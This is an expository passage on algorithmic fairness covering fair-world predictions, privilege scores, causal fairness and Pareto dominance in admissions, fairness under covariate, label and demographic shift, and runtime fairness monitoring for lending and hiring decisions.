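In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann and colleagues argue that once a society has decided to protect an attribute, modellers should measure accuracy in the fair world. They start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally and unequals unequally. What makes people equal depends on the task, and for a court it might be their probability of reoffending. The court should use a person's real probability, π, unless an attribute is protected, in which case it should use ψ, the probability the person would have if the attribute had no effect on the outcome.

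On this view, fairness requires accuracy and does not conflict with it. A model that predicts ψ perfectly may look inaccurate when compared with real outcomes, but those are the wrong outcomes to use. Bothmann and colleagues add that only decisions about people can be unfair, not a model by itself. Relying on a model can still lead to unfair decisions, even without protected attributes, because two people with identical records may have different probabilities but get the same treatment.

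They state three conditions for treating a person fairly on the basis of mapped features, and also want the model to be accurate on the mapped data:

| Condition | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|
| The prediction equals the person's own probability in the fair world | No, because nobody observes an individual's probability in any world |
| The prediction equals the average probability among people with her fair-world features | No, because this requires data from the fair world |
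| Her mapped features equal her fair-world features | Only by judging whether the mapping is plausible |
| The model is accurate on mapped records | Yes, for groups of people, using mapped records kept out of training |

The first condition is enough for fair treatment. The second and third are not necessary, although Bothmann and colleagues say they are. If a woman's own probability differs from the average for people with her features, a prediction that meets the first condition must fail the second. The third can fail without harm because errors can cancel. In the earlier rating formula, a year of experience adds two points and a test point adds half a point, so a mapping that gives a woman one year too few and four test points too many still produces the right rating.

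Only the last condition can be tested in the ordinary way, and the test measures how well the model fits data that the modeller has constructed. Bothmann and colleagues recommend testing calibration in every subgroup that a computer can identify, because a model that is calibrated for a large group can still be wrong for many people in it. Passing these tests would not show that the mapped records resemble the fair world.

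### The reoffending experiment

Bothmann and colleagues illustrated their approach on the Broward County reoffending data, with white defendants as the reference group. For non-white defendants, they mapped prior offences, charge severity, and reoffending within two years. They then trained one model on the real records and another on the mapped ones.

For non-white defendants in the test data, predictions were 9.2 percentage points lower on average in the fair world. They fell for 76% of these defendants and rose for the other 24%. The largest change was for a 63-year-old man, whose 23 prior offences became 15 and whose predicted risk fell from 83% to 30%. White defendants' predictions changed by half a percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant.

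Although this average is small, the predictions for some white defendants changed a lot. The predicted probability of reoffending for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94% to 53%, although the mapping changed nothing in her record. It fell because the fair-world model, which is trained on mapped data, gives less weight to prior offences. Thirty prior offences multiply the odds of reoffending by about 90 in the real-world model, but by only 4.5 in the fair-world model.

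White defendants are the reference group, so their fair-world outcomes are their recorded outcomes. The two models therefore make conflicting predictions about the same real event, and at least one of them is badly wrong about people like this woman. One could find out which by checking the records of white defendants with many prior offences. In general, a modeller who maps everyone to one group can test the final predictor on that group's real outcomes. This does not test the mapping, which affects only the other group.

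### Simulations with a known fair world

In a simulation, researchers can generate both the real and the fair world, then compare the estimated fair world with the true one. Bothmann and colleagues did this in lending simulations for the residual method and *fairadapt*. They measured the gap between men and women and how well each method identified the people who had suffered most from discrimination. For the second measure, they ranked people by how much their prediction differed between the real and fair worlds, once using the estimated fair world and once using the true one. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.89 for the residual method and 0.81 for *fairadapt*.

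When the graph was wrong, the residual method's correlation rose to 0.95, but its predictions for women were off by 2.4 points on average instead of 0.1. A method can therefore be good at finding the people most affected and still misestimate how much they lost.

Simulations like these can reveal programming errors, show how much estimates vary with limited data, and measure how much error a particular mistake in the graph causes. A bank cannot use them to find out whether its own graph contains that mistake, or to test the assumption that people keep their ranks.

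Real data cannot substitute for data from the true fair world. Bothmann and colleagues warn against ranking a real-world model and a fair-world model by their test scores, because each describes a different world. The fair-world model may score higher only because its outcomes are easier to predict.

### Privilege scores

*Privilege Scores* measures the difference between the two worlds with a *privilege score*, which is a person's predicted probability in the real world minus her predicted probability in the fair world. In a fictional example, a bank predicts that Amina, a mortgage applicant, has a 30% chance of repaying, but her chance in the fair world would be 97%. Her score is −67 percentage points, and she uses it to argue that the bank has discriminated against her.

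The paper also uses the scores to compare places. With other recorded features held equal, white mortgage applicants scored 22 points higher than non-white applicants in Louisiana, 10 points higher in Wisconsin and 4 points higher in New York County. The scores can also be divided among causal paths. Of the 7 points that came from non-white applicants' features in Louisiana, the loan amount contributed 3.3, the purpose of the loan 2.4 and existing debt 1.0.

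The method computes a confidence interval for each score by repeating the whole analysis on resampled records. In simulations, intervals meant to contain the true score 90% of the time did so about 97% of the time, and 94% to 95% of the time when the graph was wrong. The intervals were wide because each dataset had only 1,000 people. More data would narrow them but would not correct a wrong graph, so intervals computed with one would eventually miss the true score much more often.

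The hiring example shows another limit. Members of group 1 have a real hiring rate of 60% with a degree and 10% without one. Their fair-world predictions depend on how having a degree in the real world relates to having one in the fair world. These are the resulting privilege scores, in percentage points:

| Relation between the two worlds | With a degree | Without a degree | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
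| Ranks persist | −5 | −21.7 | −15 |
| No link | +15 | −35 | −15 |
| Complete reversal | +45 | −55 | −15 |

The group average is the same in every row, but a degree holder in group 1 is slightly disadvantaged in the first row and privileged in the second. Since no data can show which row is right, a privilege score is better evidence about a group than about an applicant like Amina.

### The case for judging by real consequences

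Corbett-Davies and Goel reject predicting for a fairer world. They recommend estimating each person's real risk as accurately as possible, using group membership if it helps, and then applying the same threshold to everyone. For example, a woman usually poses a lower risk of later violence than a man with a comparable record, so a model that ignores gender overstates women's risk. For this reason, Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women.

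Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, go further. They study a college that can admit only some of its applicants, and decision-makers who value both graduation and diversity. Each decision-maker assigns an applicant the value

P(graduates if admitted) + λ · (1 if the applicant belongs to the target group),

where the target group is one that is underrepresented in higher education. Decision-makers may disagree about λ, the value of diversity, as long as it is not negative. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if another policy that admits no more people is better in the eyes of all of them. The main theorem states that for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that meets one of several causal definitions of fairness is strongly dominated. These include counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness.

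The reasoning is largely counting. A policy can avoid being dominated only if it sets a cutoff for each group and admits the applicants above it. With two groups, choosing one cutoff determines the other, because the number of places is fixed. Path-specific fairness, as the theorem defines it, must hold separately in at least two categories of applicants, such as two age groups, so it imposes at least two equations. One freely chosen cutoff can satisfy them all only by coincidence, and a slight change in the distribution would make at least one of them fail.

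### The admissions example

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants, a third of them from the target group, and a college with places for half. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score. In this example, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their scores.

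In the simulation, fairness requires every applicant to have the same chance of admission. The chance of the applicant most likely to be admitted must equal the average chance over all the scores she might have had as a member of the other group, and every score is possible for her. Since no one has a higher chance than she does, the average can equal hers only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. The fairness requirement then gives the rest of her own group that chance too.

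The cost of such a lottery can be calculated from the equations behind the simulation:

| Policy | Admitted from target group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,667 | about 30,800 |
| Top half of each group by test score | 16,667 | about 38,500 |
| The same, with 1,000 places moved to the target group | 17,667 | about 38,300 |

The last policy is better than the lottery on both counts, so everyone who values graduation, with or without diversity, would prefer it.

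### Replies to the theorem

The lottery result depends on what the college assumes about counterfactual scores. If people keep their ranks, as the mapping methods assume, each applicant has only one possible score as a member of the other group. Admitting the top half of each group is then counterfactually fair, and no policy in the example dominates it. This is consistent with the main theorem, which applies only when the two counterfactual values vary at least partly independently. Nilforoshan and colleagues discuss a similar exception, in which race shifts every score by the same amount, but they think such cases are rare.

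Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows why data cannot settle this question. Silva, one of the inventors of counterfactual fairness, models a person's scores under the two group memberships as normally distributed with correlation ρ. A predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person is above her own group's average has the same distribution in both groups whatever ρ is, but it is counterfactually fair only if ρ is 1. Nobody observes both scores for one person, so not even an experiment could reveal ρ. The college can admit the top half of each group if ρ is 1, but if ρ is any lower, only the lottery is counterfactually fair.

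Nabi and Shpitser's constraint is also less vulnerable to this criticism than it may seem. Nilforoshan and colleagues accept that the lottery result does not apply to it, but say that the resulting policies are typically still dominated. However, the theorem needs at least two categories, and Nabi and Shpitser limit a single average over the whole population. If the whole effect of race on admission is unfair, their constraint requires only equal admission rates in this example, and admitting the top half of each group satisfies it without being dominated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), a rewritten version of the 2018 paper, defends judging policies by their consequences. It adds that the spirit of its critique extends to limits that allow a small unfair effect, as Nabi and Shpitser's do. Relaxing a constraint narrows the gap to the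 best policy but does not necessarily close it.

Another reply is that decision-makers may value fair treatment for its own sake, whereas only real-world graduations count in the theorem. Someone who agrees with Bothmann and colleagues would want to admit the applicants who would have graduated in a fair world. By that standard, a policy that produces fewer real graduates is not necessarily worse. But the college still has to teach the students it admits, and some who would have graduated in a fair world may drop out in the real one.

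Other researchers look for fair policies among the undominated ones. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), which predates the theorem, rules out any policy if another makes one group better off and neither group worse off, then chooses the least unfair policy from those that remain. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) returns to the admissions example and compares each group's graduation rate with the rate it would have if the college did not exist. Many undominated policies score perfectly on this measure, so the college still has some choice. The measure is also much less demanding than counterfactual fairness, because it concerns what the college does for each group and not how race affects its decisions.

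### What happens after the decision

A fair-world prediction can harm the people it is meant to help if they need a decision based on their real situation. Corbett-Davies and colleagues use diabetes screening as an example of a decision where patients' interests do not conflict, because a clinic can test everyone who would benefit. Suppose poor living conditions raise one group's risk from 6% to 12%, and the clinic tests patients whose risk is above 10%. A fair-world model predicts 6% for this group, so they miss a test they need, even though the injustice that raised their risk is a reason to test them.

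With loans, a fair-world correction can help or harm the borrower. Suppose repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then improves her score on average if her real chance of repaying is above two thirds. If a fair-world model predicts an 85% chance of repayment for a woman whose real chance is 70%, she gets the loan and gains 5 points on average, even if the lender loses money. If her real chance is 60%, she loses 10 points on average, and her next application becomes harder. To know whether a correction helps a borrower, the lender needs her real probability of repaying as well as her fair-world one.

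Decisions can also change the outcomes they are based on. In the simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues, admission raises the chance of graduating, from 38% to 50% for an applicant whose preparation is average for the target group. A decision can also affect people other than its subject. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, which a lender would miss if it looked only at its immediate profits and losses.

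The experiments on reoffending, income and credit described so far used existing records and did not follow anyone after a new decision, so they cannot show whether fair-world predictions help disadvantaged groups later. A trial could test this by randomly assigning applicants near a lender's threshold to decisions based on real-world or fair-world predictions and comparing their finances some years later.

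### Can anyone intervene on race or gender?

Any measurement against a fair world also depends on that world being well defined. Nilforoshan and colleagues recall a slogan in statistics, "no causation without manipulation". A researcher who speaks of the effect of race has to say what changing someone's race would mean. They note that it sometimes helps to change only what the decision-maker perceives, as in the experiments with names on job applications. Orchestras have similarly hidden musicians from the judges at auditions. Neither method helps with an effect on savings or schooling, which builds up over many years.

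Bothmann and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their mapping changes only the mediators and the outcome. A woman, for instance, could in principle have different savings and still be a woman.

But choosing which features to change still requires a claim about gender. The wrong graph in the lending simulations, for example, left out an effect of gender on age. If the women who apply for real loans are younger than the men, somebody has to decide whether gender causes the difference or the women just happen to be younger. People who think gender cannot be a cause have no factual answer. They could still treat the question as a moral choice about which differences between men and women should count, and the fair world would then not depend on any claim about what gender causes.

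Changing a mediator can be ambiguous too. A woman could have higher savings because of a gift or because of ten years of better pay, and her chance of repaying a loan might depend on which it was. This ambiguity is easier to deal with than the one about gender, because researchers can give people money or raise their pay and observe what happens.

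## When the population changes after training

A predictor can also lose its fairness when it is trained on one real population and used on another. For example, a hospital may adopt a model that another hospital trained, or a bank may use last year's model on this year's applicants. The target population exists, unlike the fair world, so the modeller can collect data from it, although outcomes usually arrive late or not at all.

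### How an unchanged predictor becomes unfair

Suppose a lender accepts salaried applicants and rejects self-employed ones. In both of two groups, 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones would repay. Half of each group is salaried when the lender tests the rule. In a later year, only 30% of group 1 is salaried, and nothing else has changed. This is pure covariate shift:

| | Group 0, both years | Group 1, first year | Group 1, later year |
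|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of all applicants | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Accepted, of those who would repay | 60% | 60% | 39% |
| Accepted, of those who would default | 20% | 20% | 10% |

The rule met three fairness criteria in the first year and none in the later one. *Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates between groups. *Equal opportunity* requires equal rates among people who would repay, and *equalized odds* requires equal rates both among people who would repay and among people who would default. If the salaried share had fallen to 30% in both groups, all the gaps between the groups' rates would have stayed at zero.

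Label shift can change acceptance rates without breaking equalized odds. Suppose group 1's repayment rate falls from 75% to 60%, but the mix of salaried and self-employed people stays the same among those who would repay and among those who would default. The lender still accepts 60% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so equalized odds still holds. But it now accepts only 44% of group 1, which opens a 6-point gap in acceptance rates between the groups. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalized odds carries over exactly under this kind of shift, while other criteria may not. Chen and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that equalized odds carries over.

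### Choosing features that behave the same everywhere

One approach uses a causal graph to find features that are safe to use in both populations. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift*, add a *context variable* to the graph, which stands for the place or year the data come from. Arrows run from it to everything that may differ between populations. A set of features S must then meet two conditions:

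- **Stable accuracy:** among people with the same S, the outcome does not depend on the context.
- **Stable fairness:** for demographic parity, S has the same distribution in every context within each group. For equalized odds, this must hold among people with the same group and outcome.

The second condition works because a group's acceptance rate depends only on the classifier and on how S is distributed in that group. Neither condition restricts the sizes of the groups, so the share of women, for instance, can change freely.

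The algorithm has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on every subset of the features and rank the subsets by their error in the source.
2. Starting with the most accurate subset, use the graph to check both conditions.
3. Stop at the first subset that meets them.
4. Train a classifier on that subset with an ordinary fairness constraint, using only source data.

If no subset passes, the algorithm returns no classifier. Twenty features have about a million subsets, so in practice the modeller has to discard some features beforehand.

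Singh and colleagues illustrate this with flu diagnosis, using age group, exposure to the virus and body temperature as features. Patients take their own temperature at some sites and clinicians take it at others, so the relation between temperature and flu differs between sites. Age and exposure meet both conditions. In 50 simulated pairs of sites with 2,000 patients each, a classifier that used all three features lost accuracy as the sites became less alike. Dropping temperature kept accuracy stable but left large differences in error rates between age groups. Adding the fairness constraint reduced these differences with little loss of accuracy. When the sites were similar, however, dropping temperature discarded useful information.

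Singh and colleagues also tested the method by predicting acute kidney injury from the hospital records of about 24,000 patients. They lowered the share of women in the training data from 40% to 25% and deleted one blood test from half of the target records. With that test excluded from the model, the fairness constraint reduced the violation of equalized odds by 47% and a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. All the records came from one dataset, and the shifts were artificial. As the researchers acknowledge, deleting values also mixes the effect of the shift with the effect of how the model fills in missing data.

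The method excludes many shifts that a lender would worry about. In the lender example, the context changes employment, which directly affects repayment. No subset of features meets both conditions, because a classifier that uses employment fails the fairness condition, and one that omits it fails the accuracy condition now that group 1's repayment rate has fallen. The modeller also cannot test most of the conditions without outcomes from the target population, so the guarantee depends on the graph being correct.

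### Training against the worst case

A modeller who has features from the target population can train for it directly. Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, assume covariate shift but need no causal graph. Their method uses outcomes from the source population, and features and group membership from both populations.

For demographic parity this is fairly simple, because the modeller can count how many people in the target the classifier would accept. Equal opportunity is harder, since it depends on who in the target would repay. The method fills in those missing outcomes pessimistically:

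1. Estimate how common each person's features are in the source relative to the target.
2. Let a second model, the *adversary*, choose the repayment probabilities that make the predictor's loss in the target as large as possible. They must still reproduce certain averages in the source, such as the average income of people who repaid, and match an estimate of how many people in each target group would repay.
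3. Train the predictor to minimise its loss against these probabilities, plus a penalty for the gap in acceptance rates among people who would repay.
4. Adjust the penalty until the estimated gap is zero.

Without the penalty, the predicted log-odds of repayment are

[pₛ(x) / pₜ(x)] · s(x),

where s(x) is a score that the method learns from the features. A score of 2 gives a probability of 88% for someone whose features are equally common in both populations. If the features are ten times rarer in the source, the same score gives 55%. The predictor becomes less confident about people unlike those in its training data.

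Rezaei and colleagues prefer this to importance weighting, which they say has no guaranteed accuracy even when the two populations are normal distributions with equal variance and slightly different means. That example is wrong, because the average weight in the target, which they require to be finite, is exp(d²), where d is the distance between the means in standard deviations. This average is 2.7 for d = 1 and about 8,100 for d = 3, so weighting deteriorates quickly as the means move apart but does not fail at once. The average does become infinite when the target's variance is at least twice the source's.

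The experiments used four datasets about reoffending, credit, drug use and heart disease, with three levels of artificial shift in each. The method had the smallest gap between groups in true positive rates, the measure used for equal opportunity, in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was the drug data with the least shift, where a method that ignores shift did better. On the reoffending and heart data, the method achieved the smaller gap but made somewhat more prediction errors than some of the alternatives.

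The fairness gap is zero only when measured on the adversary's outcomes, so there could still be a gap on real outcomes. The method also depends heavily on the ratio pₛ(x)/pₜ(x), which is hard to estimate when there are many features. The heart dataset has 279 features and only 452 people, and Rezaei and colleagues estimated the ratio from two summary variables.

### Bounding the damage in advance

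A modeller who cannot retrain a predictor may still want to know how unfair it could become. Chen and colleagues assume a limit on how far each group's distribution can move, then look for the largest fairness gap that any distribution within that limit could produce.

The bound for covariate shift, which an earlier section applied to the fair world, follows from a short argument. Let h(x) be the probability that the classifier accepts someone with features x, and w(x) the group's importance weight. The weights average to one in the source, so the group's acceptance rate changes by

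Eₛ[(w − 1)h] = Covₛ(w, h).

A covariance is at most the product of the two variables' standard deviations. The variance of h is at most β(1 − β), where β is the group's acceptance rate in the source, so this rate changes by at most √(β(1 − β) Var(w)).

In the lender example, the weights for group 1 are 0.6 for salaried applicants and 1.4 for the rest. Their variance is 0.16, so the bound is √(0.25 × 0.16) = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which equals the observed gap. The bound is tight here because the lender decides by the same feature that shifted. If only applicants' favourite sports had shifted, the bound could be just as large even though the acceptance rate would not change.

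Under label shift, the gap in acceptance rates between two groups grows by at most

Σₐ |change in group a's repayment rate| · |TPRₐ − FPRₐ|,

where TPR and FPR are the acceptance rates among people who would repay and among those who would default. In the label shift example, this is 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 6 points, again the actual gap. A classifier that decided at random would have equal TPR and FPR, so its acceptance rates would not move. More accurate classifiers have a larger difference between the two, and their fairness is therefore more exposed to label shift.

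Chen and colleagues examined 1.6 million American census records from 2014 to 2018 to see which bound applies to real changes. A statistical test suggested that states differed mostly in the features, while changes within a state over time were mostly in the share of people earning more than $50,000. Wage growth may explain part of the change over time, because the threshold stayed fixed. For classifiers trained on 2014 data from California and Texas and reused in 2018, the label shift bound exceeded the actual change in the gap between men and women but was of the same order of magnitude.

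Neither bound depends on the direction of the shift, so both overstate the risk when the groups shift in the same direction. The modeller also cannot simply add the two bounds when features and outcome rates shift at once. Without data from the target population, the modeller has to guess how large the shift might be, and the guarantee fails if the guess is too low.

### When only the sizes of groups change

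A narrower assumption allows a stronger promise. Under *demographic shift*, the shares of demographic groups change, but people within each group stay the same. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, introduced an algorithm for this case called Shifty. The modeller gives it a tolerance for unfairness, a confidence level, and either the new shares or a range for each of them. It then works as follows:

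1. Split the training records into two parts and train a candidate classifier on the first.
2. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence limit on the candidate's unfairness in the target. If only ranges are known, use the least favourable shares within them.
3. Return the candidate if the limit is below the tolerance. Otherwise, report that no solution was found.

Suppose a lender accepts women 3 percentage points less often than men in cities and 3 points more often elsewhere. If half of the men and half of the women live in cities, the overall gap is zero. In a new region where between 40% and 70% of each group live in cities, the gap could range from 0.6 points in women's favour to 1.2 points against them. Shifty would add an allowance for sampling error to the 1.2 points and compare the sum with the tolerance.

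The gap changes here because the shares of city and rural applicants shift while the lender is comparing men with women. If only the shares of men and women had changed, it would have stayed the same. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, start from this second case. With acceptance rates r₀ and r₁, and a share π of applicants in group 1, the overall acceptance rate is

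r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀).

The gap is the slope of this line. It is therefore zero if and only if the classifier's overall acceptance rate is the same for every mix of the two groups, and they propose this stability as a definition of fairness. Their method, STABLE, also keeps the overall rate close to a chosen target. It trains 30 models on data weighted towards different group shares. It then picks the mixture of these models with the lowest estimated loss, considering only mixtures whose overall rate stays near the target across a range of shares. The modeller does not need to know the new shares in advance.

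The added guarantee applies more to the overall rate than to the gap. If an ordinary constraint leaves a 5-point gap between the groups and group 1's share of the population rises by 20 points, the overall rate changes by only one point.

Taturyan and colleagues compared several methods on census data. They trained classifiers on 80,000 Californians to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, then applied them in 11 other states. Except for the unconstrained model, all the methods in the table aimed for a gap of at most 1 point between racial groups in the share of people predicted to have a high income:

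| | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest distance from target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Constraint in training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Correction after training | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

STABLE came closest to the target rate, but it was the only method in the table designed to match it. Its average gap was five times the limit. The states differ in more than their racial mix, so the assumption behind its guarantee does not hold. Only Shifty met the limit, but its low accuracy and an overall rate far from the target suggest that it gave almost everyone the same prediction. Such predictions would be fair in every population, but they would also be useless.

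Stronger models still have this weakness. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tested TabPFN-3.5, a recent version of the pretrained network for tables, on five datasets. The model scored 74.4 on average but only 49.3 in its worst group, barely above the baseline TabPFN's 47.9. If that group made up more of the target population than of the training data, overall performance would fall. Adapting the baseline model to protect its weakest groups raised its worst-group score to 72.6 and its average from 73.8 to 79.3. These scores measure performance in each group, not gaps in acceptance rates, so a model could improve on them and still accept one group far more often.

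### Checking fairness while a system runs

All of these methods are meant to secure fairness before anyone uses the predictor. Other methods check decisions as they happen. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) describes monitors for deployed systems whose inner workings are unknown. *FairMon* (2026) presents a tool that plots fairness over time, with the COMPAS reoffending data as an example.

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, explain the statistics with coin tosses. Each decision about a member of a group is a toss, and the group's acceptance rate is the coin's bias. If the rate is constant, then after t decisions it lies within

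√( log(2/δ) / (2t) )

of the observed share, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 decisions and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 points.

To compare two groups with 95% confidence, the lender can compute a 97.5% interval for each. If the intervals don't overlap, the lender can conclude that the groups differ. This takes about 220 decisions per group when the observed gap is 20 points, and about 3,500 when it is 5 points. A small lender might never have enough applicants to detect the smaller gap.

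This margin is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance. Someone who checks after every decision will almost certainly see an interval that misses the true value eventually. Cano and colleagues give a wider margin that holds simultaneously at all times. After 1,000 decisions, it is 9.4 points.

A constant acceptance rate is a poor assumption when the population is changing. Suppose the lender accepts 50% of group 1 for the first 5,000 decisions and 30% for the next 1,000. The acceptance rate over all 6,000 decisions is 46.7%, which hides most of the drop. Using only recent decisions would reveal the drop sooner but widen the margin.

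Monitors for changing rates need other assumptions. One kind requires knowing how much each decision changes the rate, for example when a rejection discourages later applicants. It subtracts the known changes to estimate the initial rate, then adds them back to get the current one. No monitor can predict the long run without assumptions, because a system that has rejected everyone so far might start accepting everyone.

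Monitoring equal opportunity is even harder because real banks learn whether applicants would have repaid only for the people they lend to. The loan example that Cano and colleagues use follows a common assumption that the bank later learns this about every applicant, including those it rejected. Acceptance rates can be monitored without repayment data.

Some systems also include an *enforcer*, or *shield*, which overrides individual decisions to keep a group's acceptance rate within a target range. One version acts only when the probability that the rate will end a period within that range falls too low. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) contrasts such interventions with methods that correct a predictor once, before deployment. Existing enforcers with the lowest expected penalty for overriding decisions assume a known, constant acceptance rate, and in 2025 Cano and colleagues knew of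 no work on enforcement with changing rates.

Overriding decisions can also treat similar people differently. Suppose a lender has to accept at least 45 of every 100 applicants from group 1, and it has accepted 36 of the first 90. It must then accept nine of the last ten, so it may give one of them a loan that it refused to an identical applicant earlier.

### How the fair-world remedies respond

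The remedies for the fair-world problem are exposed to these shifts too, because the modeller fits them to the observed distribution p at one time. In the hiring example, 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 had a degree. Averaging, mapping and constraining each gave both groups an average prediction of 45%. Now let the share of degrees in group 1 fall to 30%, and leave everything else as it was, including the three predictors:

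| | Prediction in group 1 with a degree | Without a degree | New average for group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over degrees | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Rank mapping to a 60% share | 65% | 31.7% | 41.7% | 3.3 points |
| Constraint under the old p | 75% | 25% | 40% | 5 points |

The share of group 1 with degrees fell by 10 points, so the group's average prediction falls by a tenth of what a degree adds to a member's prediction. A degree adds nothing under averaging, 33.3 points under mapping and 50 points under the constraint. Predictors that make more use of applicants' qualifications are therefore affected more when those qualifications change. The simple fair rule 0.15 + 0.5M, which never closed the indirect gap, also adds 50 points for a degree, and its gap grows from 20 to 25 points.

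Averaging meets Singh and colleagues' fairness condition here only because it discards the feature that shifted, and it does not meet their accuracy condition. The employer now hires 25% of group 1, so the prediction of 45% is 20 points too high, up from 15 before the shift. Averaging can also open a gap between the groups if it keeps a feature that shifts, such as age. Suppose it predicts 50% for older applicants and 40% for younger ones, and half of each group is young. If the young share of group 1 rises to 80%, that group's average prediction falls from 45% to 42%, 3 points below the other group's.

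The rank map fails because it gives a degree to each member of group 1 who lacks one with a fixed probability of one in three. That raises the proportion of the group with degrees from 40% to 60%. If the proportion starts at 30%, the same probability raises it only to 53.3%. To reach 60%, the modeller would have to raise the probability to three in seven.

The constraint fails because the predictor adds a fixed 15 points to every prediction for group 1. That cancelled the old difference between the groups, but the difference has since grown by 5 points. If the groups are still equal in size, the most accurate refitted predictor with equal group averages adds 17.5 points for group 1 and subtracts 17.5 for group 0, so both averages are 42.5%. The prediction for a degree holder in group 0 falls from 55% to 52.5%, although nothing about her or her group has changed.

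A constraint on the direct effect is sensitive to different changes. The natural direct effect averages over the qualifications of the baseline group, here group 0, so it can change when group 0's share of degrees falls, but not when group 1's does. The most accurate predictor with no direct effect gave group 1 an advantage of 1.25 points among people with a degree and a disadvantage of 5 points among those without. These cancel when 80% of group 0 have degrees, but at 70% they leave a direct effect of −0.6 points.

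The employer can update the map or close the gap again using only the new applicants' features and groups, without waiting for outcomes. Whether to update depends on why the share of degrees fell. If group 1's schools have become worse, the larger correction compensates for a larger injustice. But if the employer has advertised more widely and more people without degrees now apply, the updated map would raise the prediction for a member of group 1 without a degree from 31.7% to 36.4% only because more people like her had applied.
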